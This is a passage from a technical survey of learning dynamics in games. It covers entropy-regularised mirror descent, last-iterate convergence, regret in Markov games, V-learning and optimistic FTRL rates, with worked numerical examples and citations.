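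The divergence proof shows why the bonus helps. Let (x\*, y\*) now be the equilibrium of the new game. With the bonus, the learner acts on Q(a) − τ ln x(a) instead of Q(a). The payoff terms of the two players still cancel, as before, but the bonus terms do not. To first order in η, the summed divergence now changes by

$$-\eta\tau\big(D(x^*,x_t)+D(x_t,x^*)+D(y^*,y_t)+D(y_t,y^*)\big).$$

This inward pull is of order ητ and opposes the outward drift, which is of order η². The pull is stronger than the drift if η is small enough compared with τ. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, any τ above about 0.0125 turns the outward spiral into an inward one near the equilibrium.

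Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prove the general version for an algorithm they call magnetic mirror descent. It is the update with the exact entropy bonus from the second section, or more generally with a penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy, the "magnet". The entropy bonus is the case of a uniform magnet. If L is the largest absolute payoff and

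$$\eta\le\frac{\tau}{L^2},$$

then every round divides the bound on the summed divergence from the new equilibrium by 1 + ητ. Subtracting ½ from every payoff leaves the policies unchanged and reduces L from 1 to ½, so the condition becomes η ≤ 4τ.

*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) combines the entropy bonus with an optimistic forecast. With L = ½ and τ up to ½, the step size can be as large as ½ however small τ is, and the divergence bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round. At τ = 0.01, the plain update needs about 2,500 rounds to reduce its bound by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, and the optimistic one needs about 200. At τ = 0.001, they need about 250,000 and 2,000. As τ shrinks, the number of rounds grows like 1/τ² for the plain update but only like 1/τ for the optimistic one.

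The forecast allows large steps. The bonus adds the power 1 − ητ to the update, which shrinks the influence of every past payoff in each round, so an old lead fades even if no opposite payoffs cancel it. Cen and colleagues' guarantee has no game-dependent constant apart from the size of the payoffs, and it does not require a unique Nash equilibrium in the original game.

### What the bonus costs

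The policies settle at an equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus, which can differ from the original game's equilibrium. At this new equilibrium, x\* maximises ⟨Q, x⟩ plus τ times the entropy of x. Switching to another policy can therefore raise a player's payoff, excluding the bonus, by at most τ times the difference in entropy, which is at most τ ln A for A actions. With ten actions and τ = 0.01, each player could gain up to 0.023 by deviating. This error doesn't appear in matching pennies, because the equilibrium is already uniform and the bonus doesn't move it.

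Reducing τ reduces the error but slows convergence. To guarantee a duality gap of at most ε, Cen and colleagues set τ to ε/4 divided by the sum of the logarithms of the two players' numbers of actions. For ten actions each and ε = 0.01, τ is about 0.00054, and with η = ½ their bound guarantees this gap after about 50,000 rounds. The bound of Syrgkanis and colleagues from the previous section guarantees the same gap for average play after about 920 rounds of Optimistic Hedge. Both numbers are upper limits, and actual runs may need far fewer rounds, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how many more rounds a guarantee for the final policy requires.

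A fixed τ has to be chosen for one target accuracy. Players can instead start with a large τ and shrink it during learning. In a matrix game with full feedback, they can hold τ fixed until their policies are close to the equilibrium for that τ, then halve it and repeat. Cen and colleagues regard this as a straightforward extension. With the plain update, η has to shrink along with τ.

Less is known about the schedules people use in practice. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train agents for games with hidden information, reports no known convergence result for this method when τ shrinks gradually or when the magnet moves. Moving the magnet is another way to remove the bias. If the magnet slowly follows the current policy and both reach a Nash equilibrium, the penalty there is zero and nothing pulls the policy away.

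Sokota and colleagues tested both approaches on four small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker, using a table of probabilities for every decision point. Both approaches brought the current policies steadily closer to equilibrium, and did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for such games. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, still did best overall. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because they applied the update separately at each decision point using Q-values, so I take them as encouraging evidence about shrinking τ, not as a substitute for the missing proof.

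Cen and colleagues also extend their method to zero-sum Markov games, where the players have to learn the values of later states at the same time.

### Bandit feedback makes settling harder

Under bandit feedback, average play can reach a duality gap of order $T^{-1/2}$. Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that the current policies cannot match this rate if the players don't see each other's actions.

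The proof uses a family of games with two actions per player, in which player 2's equilibrium policy always plays each action with probability 1/2. Player 1's equilibrium policy depends on a small unknown number ε, and player 1 has to learn the sign of ε to play well. But when player 2 plays the equilibrium policy, player 1's two actions have the same expected payoff whatever ε is, so the payoffs carry no information about its sign. If player 2's policy is off by $\delta_t$ in round t, player 1 can learn the sign only once the sum of $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$ over the rounds played reaches some constant. Last-iterate convergence requires $\delta_t$ to go to zero, so the information player 1 gets per round also goes to zero.

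Suppose $\delta_t$ shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$. Its squares then add up to about $\sqrt{T}$, so player 1 can detect an $\varepsilon$ no smaller than about $T^{-1/4}$. This gives the best rate if the gap has to be small with high probability. If the gap only has to be small on average, player 2 can do better by deviating a lot in a small fraction of rounds, about $t^{-1/3}$, which improves the rate to $T^{-1/3}$. Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that match these limits up to logarithmic factors. One of them, mirror descent with strong regularisation, reaches $T^{-1/4}$ but requires knowing $T$ in advance.

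Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10⁴ rounds at the rate $T^{-1/2}$, 10⁶ at $T^{-1/3}$ and 10⁸ at $T^{-1/4}$. Hait and colleagues prove that when players see their opponent's actions, their current policies can reach $T^{-1/2}$ with high probability, because they can estimate the payoff table directly. The algorithm changes its policies only about $\log T$ times, each time solving the estimated game with a log barrier added to keep the players exploring.

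### Beyond zero-sum games

Both repairs rely on a cancellation that occurs when two players' payoffs add up to a constant. In general-sum games, it is unclear whether any update that takes little compute could always converge to a Nash equilibrium.

In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that the answer is no. They consider rules that compute the next policies from the current ones. An earlier theorem gave a game with three actions per player in which no such rule, however much computation it uses, converges from every start to exactly the game's Nash equilibria. That game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost any small change would destroy.

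In nondegenerate games a convergent rule always exists. One can compute an equilibrium beforehand and move the policies straight towards it, slowing down near any other equilibrium, but this requires solving the game first. The conjecture is that if a rule converges in every nondegenerate game and takes only polynomial time per step, then P = PPAD. Nash equilibria could then be computed quickly, which most researchers doubt. A mirror-descent step takes only polynomial time. So if the conjecture holds and P ≠ PPAD, mirror descent cannot converge in every nondegenerate game under any choice of regulariser and step size that makes the next policies depend only on the current ones.

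Biggar and colleagues prove results of this kind for three special families of rules. In one family, the rule moves towards a fixed equilibrium, so a single step reveals a line that passes through an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time, so a rule that was quick to compute would give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium in general.

The general case is harder because a rule whose steps are easy to compute can still take exponentially many of them to converge. Biggar and colleagues also show that a proof that works by querying an unknown rule at polynomially many points is unlikely to succeed. If P ≠ PPAD, there are games in which an adversary can answer every query with a step of a well-known, easily computed rule, then construct a convergent rule that agrees with all the answers.

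## Why does low regret at every state not give low regret in a Markov game?

In a Markov game, each player runs a separate copy of the update at every state and step, and with η = √(8 ln A/(H²T)) the regret of each copy is at most H√(T ln A/2). These bounds add up to a bound for the whole game if the opponents can't influence which states a player reaches, but not in general.

### The value-difference identity

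Take one player i and one alternative policy π′. Let $Q^t_h(s,\cdot)$ be the player's Q-values in episode t, when everyone follows $\pi^t$. Let $w^t_h(s)$ be the visitation weight, the probability that π′ reaches state s at step h against the opponents' policies of episode t. Then

$$V_{i,1}^{\pi'\times\pi^t_{-i}}(s_1)-V_{i,1}^{\pi^t}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s w^t_h(s)\,\big\langle Q^t_h(s,\cdot),\ \pi'_h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi^t_{i,h}(\cdot\mid s)\big\rangle .$$

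The inner product is the local advantage of π′ at s, which is what the player would gain by using π′ for that one step and its current policy afterwards. Summing both sides over the T episodes gives the player's regret against π′.

To prove the identity, let $G_h(s)$ be the gap between the values of π′ and $\pi^t$ from state s at step h onwards, and let $Q'_h$ be the Q-values when the player follows π′. Adding and subtracting $\langle Q^t_h,\pi'_h\rangle$ gives

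$$G_h(s)=\langle Q'_h,\pi'_h\rangle-\langle Q^t_h,\pi^t_{i,h}\rangle=\langle Q^t_h,\ \pi'_h-\pi^t_{i,h}\rangle+\langle Q'_h-Q^t_h,\ \pi'_h\rangle .$$

For any action, $Q'_h$ and $Q^t_h$ include the same reward at step h and the same probabilities for the next state, because the opponents play the same way in both. They differ only by the expected gap at the next state. So $G_h(s)$ is the local advantage at s plus the expected value of $G_{h+1}$ at the next state under π′. Applying this rule from $s_1$ until the episode ends, where the gap is zero, shows that $G_1(s_1)$ is the sum of the local advantages at every step and state, each multiplied by the probability that π′ reaches that state at that step.

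We can check this on the two-step game from the first section. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 0.9 in the start state and 0.8 in the open state, while player 1 tosses a fair coin in both. Player 1 reaches the open state half the time and wins half the time there, so it earns 0.25. Always showing heads would earn 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a gain of 0.47. In the start state, the Q-values of heads and tails are 0.45 and 0.05, so heads has a local advantage of 0.20 over a fair coin. In the open state, its local advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30. This is weighted by 0.9, the probability of reaching the open state by always showing heads, although player 1's own policy reaches it only half the time. The total is 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47, which matches the gain.

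For alternatives with memory, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* uses the same identity with whole histories in place of states.

### When the weights stay constant

Suppose the opponents can affect a player's rewards but not its transitions. Then π′ reaches each state with the same probability in every episode, and the weights no longer depend on t. The sum over episodes can move inside:

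$$\sum_{h}\sum_s w_h(s)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\langle Q^t_h(s,\cdot),\ \pi'_h-\pi^t_{i,h}\big\rangle\ \le\ \sum_h\sum_s w_h(s)\,H\sqrt{\frac{T\ln A}{2}}=H^2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln A}{2}} .$$

The last equality holds because the weights at each step sum to 1, which is also why the number of states S doesn't appear. The Q-values still change between episodes, partly because the player changes its own policies at later steps, but the single-learner bound holds for any sequence of payoffs.

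With H = 20, ten actions and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 42,900, while the largest possible regret is 200,000. Q-values at step h are at most H − h + 1, so a player can scale η to that range at each step. This replaces the factor H² with H(H+1)/2 and lowers the bound to about 22,500.

*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) studies this case for a single learner whose rewards can change arbitrarily at every time step while the transitions stay fixed and known, such as a shop manager who knows the distribution of demand but faces changing prices. Its method runs one no-regret algorithm in each state and feeds it the Q-values of the current policy. Treating every deterministic policy as one action of a matrix game would be impractical, because S states give $A^S$ policies, and the regret bound would grow with √S. The proof uses a version of the identity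 above and relies on the comparison policy's state distribution not depending on time.

Their learner never restarts from a fixed state, so its actual state distribution lags behind the one its current policy would eventually produce. They handle this by requiring the algorithm in each state to change slowly. The average regret is of order √(log A/T) times the square of the mixing time, which measures how quickly the state distribution under a policy stops depending on the starting state. The regret does not depend on the number of states.

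### When the weights change

If the opponents' actions affect transitions, the weights change whenever the opponents change their policies. Low regret at each state then does not guarantee that the weighted sum in the identity is small.

Suppose the two actions at some state have payoffs (1, 0) in odd episodes and (0, 1) in even ones. A learner that plays uniformly earns ½ in each episode, and each fixed action earns the same on average, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. Now suppose the alternative policy reaches this state only in odd episodes and plays the first action there. The weights are then 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The local advantage is ½ in each of the T/2 odd episodes, so the weighted regret is T/4.

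The two-step game produces these numbers if player 2 shows heads twice in odd episodes and tails twice in even episodes, while player 1 tosses a fair coin in each state. The table gives player 1's expected reward for 1,000 episodes.

| Player 1 at the start, then in the open state | Odd episodes | Even episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 500 | 500 |
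| Heads, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin, fair coin | 125 | 125 | 250 |

Player 1 has zero ordinary regret in both the start state and the open state, but its regret in the game is 250, or T/4. The entropy update with a small step size does no better, because the alternating payoffs keep the policy close to uniform.

Player 1 reaches the open state half the time in every episode, so reweighting its updates by that frequency doesn't help. No other single set of weights is correct either, because the heads–heads policy reaches the open state only in odd episodes, when heads wins there, and the tails–tails policy reaches it only in even episodes, when tails wins there.

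A player that tossed one coin per episode and showed the same side twice would earn 500 and have no regret. This strategy is a mixture of whole policies, which independent coin tosses at each state can't reproduce. A learner could treat whole policies as actions, as in the method that Even-Dar and colleagues rejected, but it would have to track exponentially many of them. Hardness proofs, covered in a later section, give reason to doubt that a fast general method exists. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) notes that earlier regret bounds for decision problems with changing transitions scale with the amount of change and can grow in proportion to T.

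### Slow drift can also be costly

Opponents that learn with small steps don't switch from heads to tails every episode, so in self-play the weights drift instead of jumping. The single-learner proof shows what drift costs. For one state, multiply the inequality for episode t by a weight $w_t$ before adding up the episodes. If u is what the alternative policy plays there, the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\langle Q_t,u-x_t\rangle\le\frac1\eta\Big(w_1D(u,x_1)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}(w_t-w_{t-1})\,D(u,x_t)\Big)+\frac{\eta H^2}{8}\sum_{t=1}^T w_t .$$

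With constant weights, the sum containing $w_t-w_{t-1}$ vanishes. If the weights change, this sum causes the same problem as a changing step size did for mirror descent, because the KL divergence $D(u,x_t)$ has no upper bound.

Erez and colleagues give an example in which a single change causes high regret. A state is unreachable for the first third of the episodes, while action 2 has payoff 1 there and action 1 has payoff 0. Then the state becomes part of every episode and the payoffs swap. Under full feedback the learner updates its policy at the state even while it is unreachable, so it enters the second third with a strong preference for action 2, now the worse action. For follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), they prove regret of at least T/6 for any step size and any regulariser that treats the actions alike. The entropy update with a fixed η and a uniform start plays the same policies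 as FTRL, so the bound applies to it too. Using an optimistic forecast or spreading the change over √T episodes doesn't prevent the high regret.

With T = 3,000 and the usual step for two actions, η = 0.043, the entropy update loses about 1,000. Its ordinary regret at that state is only about 16, because its gains while the state was unreachable offset most of that loss. Mirror descent with squared distance and the same η loses about 24, because its projection discards the advantage that one action built up earlier. The example is a decision problem whose transitions change for external reasons, not a game between learners, so it rules out one way of proving a bound for self-play but does not show that self-play fails.

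A regulariser with a bounded divergence, such as squared distance or the smoothed entropy, therefore removes one obstacle. If the divergence never exceeds B, drift adds at most B/η times the total change in the weights to the regret. That change still needs a bound. Erez and colleagues prove that from one episode to the next, the changes in any fixed policy's weights, added over all states and steps, total at most H² times the sum of the opponents' policy movements. A policy's movement is its largest change at any state, measured as the sum of absolute changes in the action probabilities.

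The Q-values also drift, because policy changes at later steps alter the values of earlier actions. For H of at least 2, one episode changes a Q-value by at most 2H² times the sum of all the players' movements. This drift doesn't affect the √T bound, which holds for arbitrary payoffs, but it limits optimistic updates, because their forecast errors are these changes in Q-values.

Smaller steps slow both drifts, since each update moves a policy by an amount proportional to ηH. But they also slow learning, and the two effects cancel in the bound. Over T episodes, the weights change by a total of order mH³ηT. Multiplying this by B/η gives a term of order mH³BT, which is linear in T and doesn't depend on η.

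A step size small enough to keep the weights nearly fixed can be too small for the policies to learn much. For example, take two players, H = 2 and 10,000 episodes, and use the entropy update, which moves a policy by at most ηH/2 per episode. To guarantee that the weights change by no more than 1 in total, η must be at most 1/40,000. Suppose one action's Q-value exceeds another's by 2, the largest possible difference, in every episode. After 10,000 episodes, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's has grown by a factor of only 1.65.

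Any bound for self-play therefore needs either an argument that the policies move less than this worst case or a way to keep the weights steady while still learning quickly. In matrix games, optimistic updates and bounds on movement improve on a √T rate that players already get without them. Erez and colleagues point out that in Markov games their approach needs these tools to get any regret that grows more slowly than T. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* uses smaller step sizes for earlier steps of the episode than for later ones, because only policy changes at earlier steps can change the weights at a later step.

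### Games in which each player controls its own chain

The difficulty disappears if each player has its own state that other players' actions don't affect, even if rewards depend on everyone's states and actions. *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Qin and Etesami, 2024) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. A household's state is its stored energy, which depends on its own consumption and the local weather. The price it pays for extra energy depends on total demand, so households affect each other's costs but not each other's batteries. The model requires that no two households share a battery and that their weather be independent, which is plausible only if they live far apart.

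In such a game, the weights of any fixed alternative are constant, so the bound H²√(T ln A/2) applies to every player. Self-play improves the rate further, as Erez and colleagues prove that under full feedback their algorithm has swap regret of at most 288H²S^{3/2}A^{7/2}m ln T. However, the constant is so large that for two players with two actions, three states and H = 2, this bound is smaller than the √T bound only after about 2.7 trillion episodes.

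Qin and Etesami study players who care about their long-run average reward. Each player chooses an occupancy measure instead of action probabilities. This measure gives the fraction of time the player spends in each state taking each action and moving to each next state. The fractions must sum to 1, and the player must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Because the players' chains are independent, their occupancy measures multiply to give the joint distribution of states and actions. If the opponents' occupancy measures are fixed, a player's average reward is therefore linear in its own. This turns the Markov game into a game with a single state, in which each player picks a point in a polytope and mirror descent works as before. Dividing the time spent on an action in a state by the total time spent in that state recovers the policy.

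The players in their model don't know their own transition probabilities and see only their own states, actions and rewards. Each player keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities, narrows it as data arrive, and runs mirror descent over the occupancy measures consistent with that range. It also spends some minimum fraction of time on every state and action to explore, which introduces a small error ε. The step sizes can't shrink too fast or too slowly. A step size of 1/k in the k-th update is allowed, but 1/√k shrinks too slowly.

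With high probability, the players' current policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if the game has a variationally stable equilibrium, meaning that from any other point the players' combined payoff gradients point towards it. This condition is demanding, and matching pennies, a game of this type with one state per player, doesn't meet it. The gradients there have no component towards or away from the equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply. The same cancellation made plain mirror descent cycle in the previous section.

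Qin and Etesami (2023), in *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games*, prove polynomial-time convergence without any condition on rewards, but in a weaker sense, measured by the averaged Nikaido–Isoda gap. The policies themselves can't approach a Nash equilibrium this fast in every such game unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, because these games include matrix games, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

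In both versions, the players hold their policies fixed until everyone has tried every action in every state, and they need a signal telling them when to update. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the signal. Each player updates after every observation, and recomputes its range of plausible transition probabilities only when its number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two. For arbitrary rewards, the average regret against any fixed policy is of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, so average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound depends on the size of each player's own chain, not on the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

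## How do algorithms reach an equilibrium by changing value estimates slowly?

Low regret at every state doesn't guarantee low regret in a general Markov game, because how much each state matters changes with the opponents' policies. As Cai, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, most algorithms for these games therefore aim directly for a CCE or a CE instead of low regret. After the players have learned for a while, a separate procedure constructs an equilibrium from their past policies.

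The method resembles solving a game backwards. No state follows the last step, so each state there is a matrix game with fixed payoffs, and the matrix-game results apply. One step earlier, an action's payoff is its reward plus the value of the next state, which depends on what the players have learned at the last step. If the estimate of that value changes slowly, each state at the earlier step is also nearly a fixed matrix game, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

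### How slowly the values should move

Let V be a player's estimate of the value of a state. In round t, the player replaces it with

$$V^{t}=(1-\alpha_t)\,V^{t-1}+\alpha_t\,(\text{newest payoff}),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

where the newest payoff is the reward plus the current estimate for the next state. This choice of α_t comes from a 2018 analysis of single-agent Q-learning. In the first round α_1 = 1, so the initial guess drops out. After t rounds, the estimate is a weighted average of all past payoffs, in which round i has the weight

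$$\alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j).$$

With H = 10 and 100 rounds, the newest payoff has a weight of 0.1 and the last ten payoffs have a combined weight of 0.67. In a plain average, these weights would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Weighting recent rounds more heavily limits how much errors grow. An error at step h+1 in round i enters the estimates at step h in every later round t, with weight $\alpha_t^i$. Over all later rounds these weights add up to 1 + 1/H, so an error grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H < e ≈ 2.72 as it passes back through H steps. With a plain average, the weights would add up to about ln(T/i), and compounding over the steps would give a power of ln T that increases with H.

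At the other extreme, α_t = 1 makes V the value of the current policies. This eager update removes the problem of old errors but lets the payoffs at earlier states swing with the policies at later ones. In the two-step game from the first section, showing heads at the start earns player 1 the value v of the open state times the probability that player 2 shows heads. Suppose v is 0.8 and that probability is 0.9 in half the rounds, and v is 0.2 and the probability is 0.1 in the other half. Heads then earns 0.37 on average, but it earns only 0.25 when computed from the average value of 0.5 and player 2's averaged policy. A regret bound controls the 0.37, while whether the averaged policies form an equilibrium depends on the 0.25. The two numbers are close if v stays near 0.5.

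Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) compare slow and eager value updates in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games*, using a zero-sum game with two steps, four states and two actions. With slow values, the duality gap of the averaged policies fell roughly like $T^{-0.57}$ for the plain entropy update and $T^{-0.84}$ for the optimistic one. With eager values, it fell only like $T^{-0.31}$ when η = $T^{-1/2}$ and didn't seem to converge when η = 1. Under eager updates, the second-step policies still approached equilibrium, but the first-step policies oscillated around a lasting error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed the game to provoke this, with first-step rewards about a tenth the size of the second-step ones and a carefully chosen starting policy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about typical games, but it shows that the problem can occur with only two steps.

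### The weighted regret

Because the value estimate weights round i by $\alpha_t^i$, the learner's regret at a state must use the same weights:

$$\mathrm{reg}^t=\max_u\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,\langle Q_i,\,u-x_i\rangle .$$

Here $x_i$ is the player's policy at that state in round i and $Q_i$ is the payoff vector computed from the value estimates. The weights sum to 1, so this is an average regret, and it should go to zero.

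The entropy update achieves this if it weights past payoffs in the same proportions:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{\eta_t}{w_t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}w_iQ_i(a)\Big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\alpha_t^t}{\alpha_t^1}.$$

The ratio $w_i/w_j$ equals $\alpha_t^i/\alpha_t^j$ for every t, so the learner doesn't need to know when play will stop. With H = 10, the second payoff counts 11 times as much as the first. If η is fixed, the same update reads

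$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ x_t(a)^{(t-1)/(t+H-1)}\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)},$$

which has the form of the entropy-bonus update with a pull towards uniform that fades as t grows.

For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that the averaged policies are close to an equilibrium if the weighted regret is small at every state. Up to a constant, the duality gap of these policies is at most H times the final weighted regret plus H² ln T times the average over rounds of the largest weighted regret at any state. The players average their policies separately at each state with the weights $\alpha_T^t$, which is safe here because the payoffs at each state barely change.

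The theorem also shows why eager updates are hard to analyse. When α_t = 1, all the weight falls on the newest round, so the weighted regret is the most a player could gain by deviating in that round alone. No-regret learning doesn't guarantee that this gain becomes small, because a learner's policies can keep cycling while its average regret goes to zero.

### V-learning

V-learning applies the same idea under bandit feedback. Jin and colleagues presented it in 2021 as a way to turn any suitable bandit algorithm into a learner for Markov games. Song, Mei and Bai, and separately Mao and Basar, published overlapping results the same year.

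For each state and step, a player stores a value estimate, a count of visits and a policy. The estimate starts at its maximum, H − h + 1, and the policy starts uniform. On the t-th visit to a state s at step h, the player does the following:

1. It draws an action from its policy and observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its running value estimate towards r + V(s′) + β_t with weight α_t, where β_t is a bonus explained below. If the result exceeds H − h + 1, the player uses H − h + 1 as the value.
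3. It passes the loss (H − r − V(s′))/H, which lies between 0 and 1, to a bandit algorithm for that state and step, which returns the new policy.

The players never observe each other's actions or communicate during learning. Each stores HS value estimates and needs no table over joint actions.

Jin and colleagues use a modified Exp3 as the bandit algorithm. It weights its loss estimates by $w_t$, as above, and divides an observed loss by x(a) + γ_t instead of x(a). This slightly underestimates the losses of rare actions, but it keeps the estimates small enough for the bound to hold with high probability instead of only on average. The step size is

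$$\eta_t=\gamma_t=\sqrt{\frac{H\ln A}{A\,t}}.$$

This step size is √H times the one Exp3 uses when the horizon is unknown, because only about the last t/H visits carry much weight. For ten actions, H = 10 and 100 visits, η is 0.15 instead of 0.048. Since t counts visits to one state at one step, a rarely visited state keeps a large step size. The weighted regret is of order √(HA ln A/t), up to a logarithmic factor from the high-probability bound. Mao and Basar instead use a stabilised form of mirror descent, which fixes the problem with shrinking steps described earlier.

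The bonus β_t, of order √(H³A/t) up to logarithms, makes the players explore. It keeps each player's value estimate above what that player could earn by best responding to the algorithm's output policy. Rarely visited states have high estimates, so actions that lead there look attractive until the players have learned more. Without the bonus, the players might stop visiting a state because of a few unlucky rewards.

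### How many episodes V-learning needs

To bound the error, Jin and colleagues pair each optimistic estimate with a pessimistic one that subtracts the bonus. The players don't compute the pessimistic estimate, which appears only in the proof. The value of the output policy lies above the pessimistic estimate, so the gap between the two estimates limits what any player can gain by deviating.

At each step, the gap is at most a weighted average of earlier gaps at the next step, plus a term of order √(H³A/n) for the n-th visit. Adding these terms over the N visits to one state gives about √(H³AN). If K episodes spread over S states, the total for one step is at most about √(H³SAK). Summing over H steps and dividing by K gives an error of order

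$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5SA}{K}},$$

so an ε-CCE takes about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithms. The factor e from the error growth is part of the constant.

Here A is the largest number of actions any one player has, not the number of joint actions. For ten players with ten actions each, H = 5, S = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 62.5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for an earlier centralised method is H⁴S² times the number of joint actions, divided by ε², which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

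Any algorithm needs at least order H³SA/ε² episodes, so V-learning may use H² times as many as necessary. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of H to the slow value updates and think a finer regret analysis could remove the other. The bounds of Song, Mei and Bai and of Mao and Basar are larger than Jin and colleagues' by another factor of H.

In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in H⁵SA/ε² episodes. Finding a correlated equilibrium requires a bandit algorithm with low weighted swap regret, which raises the number of episodes to H⁵SA²/ε².

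### Turning the history into an equilibrium

V-learning outputs a procedure for sampling from the policies the players used during learning, rather than the final policy or a table of average probabilities. To run it, the players draw one episode k uniformly from the K they have played. At each step, they take the t visits to the current state at that step before episode k, draw one of them, the i-th with probability $\alpha_t^i$, and play the policies they used on that visit. The episode of that visit becomes k for the next step.

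Suppose k starts at 700 and the first state has had 699 visits. The players might draw the 684th, which took place in episode 684. They play their policies from that episode, move to a new state, and then draw only from visits to that state before episode 684. This retraces how the players built the value estimates, since each payoff they averaged used the next state's estimate at the time.

All players must draw the same index, so they need a shared random seed when they play the output, but not while they learn. In a two-player zero-sum game, they can draw separately.

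The procedure removes the obstacle of changing visitation weights. When a player deviates and reaches a state with index k, the opponents' past policies appear there in the proportions $\alpha_t^i$, whichever route led to that state. The learner knows these weights in advance and has low regret under them. If $\delta_h$ is the most a player can gain from step h onwards, the proof needs only that

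$$\delta_h^t\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,\delta_{h+1}^i+\text{weighted regret at step }h .$$

The inequality holds even if the deviating player learns the sampled index after each step, so the guarantee covers alternatives with memory.

But this guarantee covers only the output. The policies that the players use during the K episodes can have high regret, because the visitation weights still change from one episode to the next. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* makes this objection to V-learning and related algorithms. V-learning therefore computes an equilibrium from experience but does not guarantee players good rewards while they learn.

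To play the output, each player must also store its policies from the whole history, which takes space proportional to HSAK. For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues give a version whose value estimates never increase. It outputs an ordinary Markov policy that takes only HSA numbers to store, but the players must exchange some information at the end about when their estimates last changed.

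### Faster rates under full feedback

Under full feedback, the players need no exploration bonus. They update all states at once in each round, and the error no longer depends on the number of states S. They can approximate full feedback by sampling, and Cai and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

With slow values, η of order 1/√T and the plain entropy update, the error is of order H^{7/2}/√T. Optimistic updates improve on this because both the opponents' policies and the value estimates change slowly, so the last payoff is a good forecast. Zhang, Liu and colleagues bound the weighted regret at every state by a constant times

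$$\frac{H^2\ln A}{\eta t}+\eta^5H^6 .$$

The two terms have the same order in T when η is of order $T^{-1/6}$, which gives an error bound of order $T^{-5/6}$. In the experiment, the error with η = 1 fell like 1/T, which suggested that the bound was loose.

*$O(T^{-1})$ Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (Yang and Ma, 2022) proves the faster rate for zero-sum games with a constant step size. With η = 1/(8H²), the duality gap of the averaged policies is at most 5120 H⁵ ln A/T. Because the constant is large, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 38 million rounds, even for H = 2 and ten actions.

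The proof is difficult because the errors in the value estimates depend on the larger of the two players' regrets, while the optimistic argument bounds only the sum of the regrets. In a zero-sum matrix game, this sum can't be negative, so the proof can limit how much the policies move and therefore each player's regret. In a Markov game, the sum can be negative because the payoff matrices change. Yang and Ma show that it never falls far below zero, with a bound that depends on the errors in the value estimates. They also remove a factor of ln T from an inequality about the weights, because the factor would make their induction over the H steps fail.

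For games with more players or mixed interests, Zhang, Liu and colleagues proved a CCE error of order $T^{-3/4}$. Cai and colleagues then proved an error of order $\log^2 T/T$ for a CE, which is also a CCE. Their method combines slow value updates with optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), using the log barrier as the regulariser.

A bound on the sum of the players' swap regrets also bounds each player's swap regret, because swap regret is never negative (replacing every action with itself is an allowed swap). The log barrier has curvature 1/p² at probability p, so it penalizes relative changes in probability. This suits methods for low swap regret, which typically run one learner per action and play the stationary distribution of the Markov chain that the learners' policies form. That distribution changes little when the relative changes in the learners' probabilities are small.

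Weichao Mao and colleagues (2024) divide play into stages, and the players keep their value estimates fixed within each stage. This method gives errors of order $A^{2.5}$ log T/T for CE and log⁵T/T for CCE. The CCE result uses the constants from the matrix-game analysis by Daskalakis and colleagues. Yorulmaz and Basar put the constant at about 10⁸ and say the guarantee applies only when T is at least about 10⁸AH⁴, which is about 3.2 billion rounds even with two actions and H = 2.

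### An adaptive step at every state

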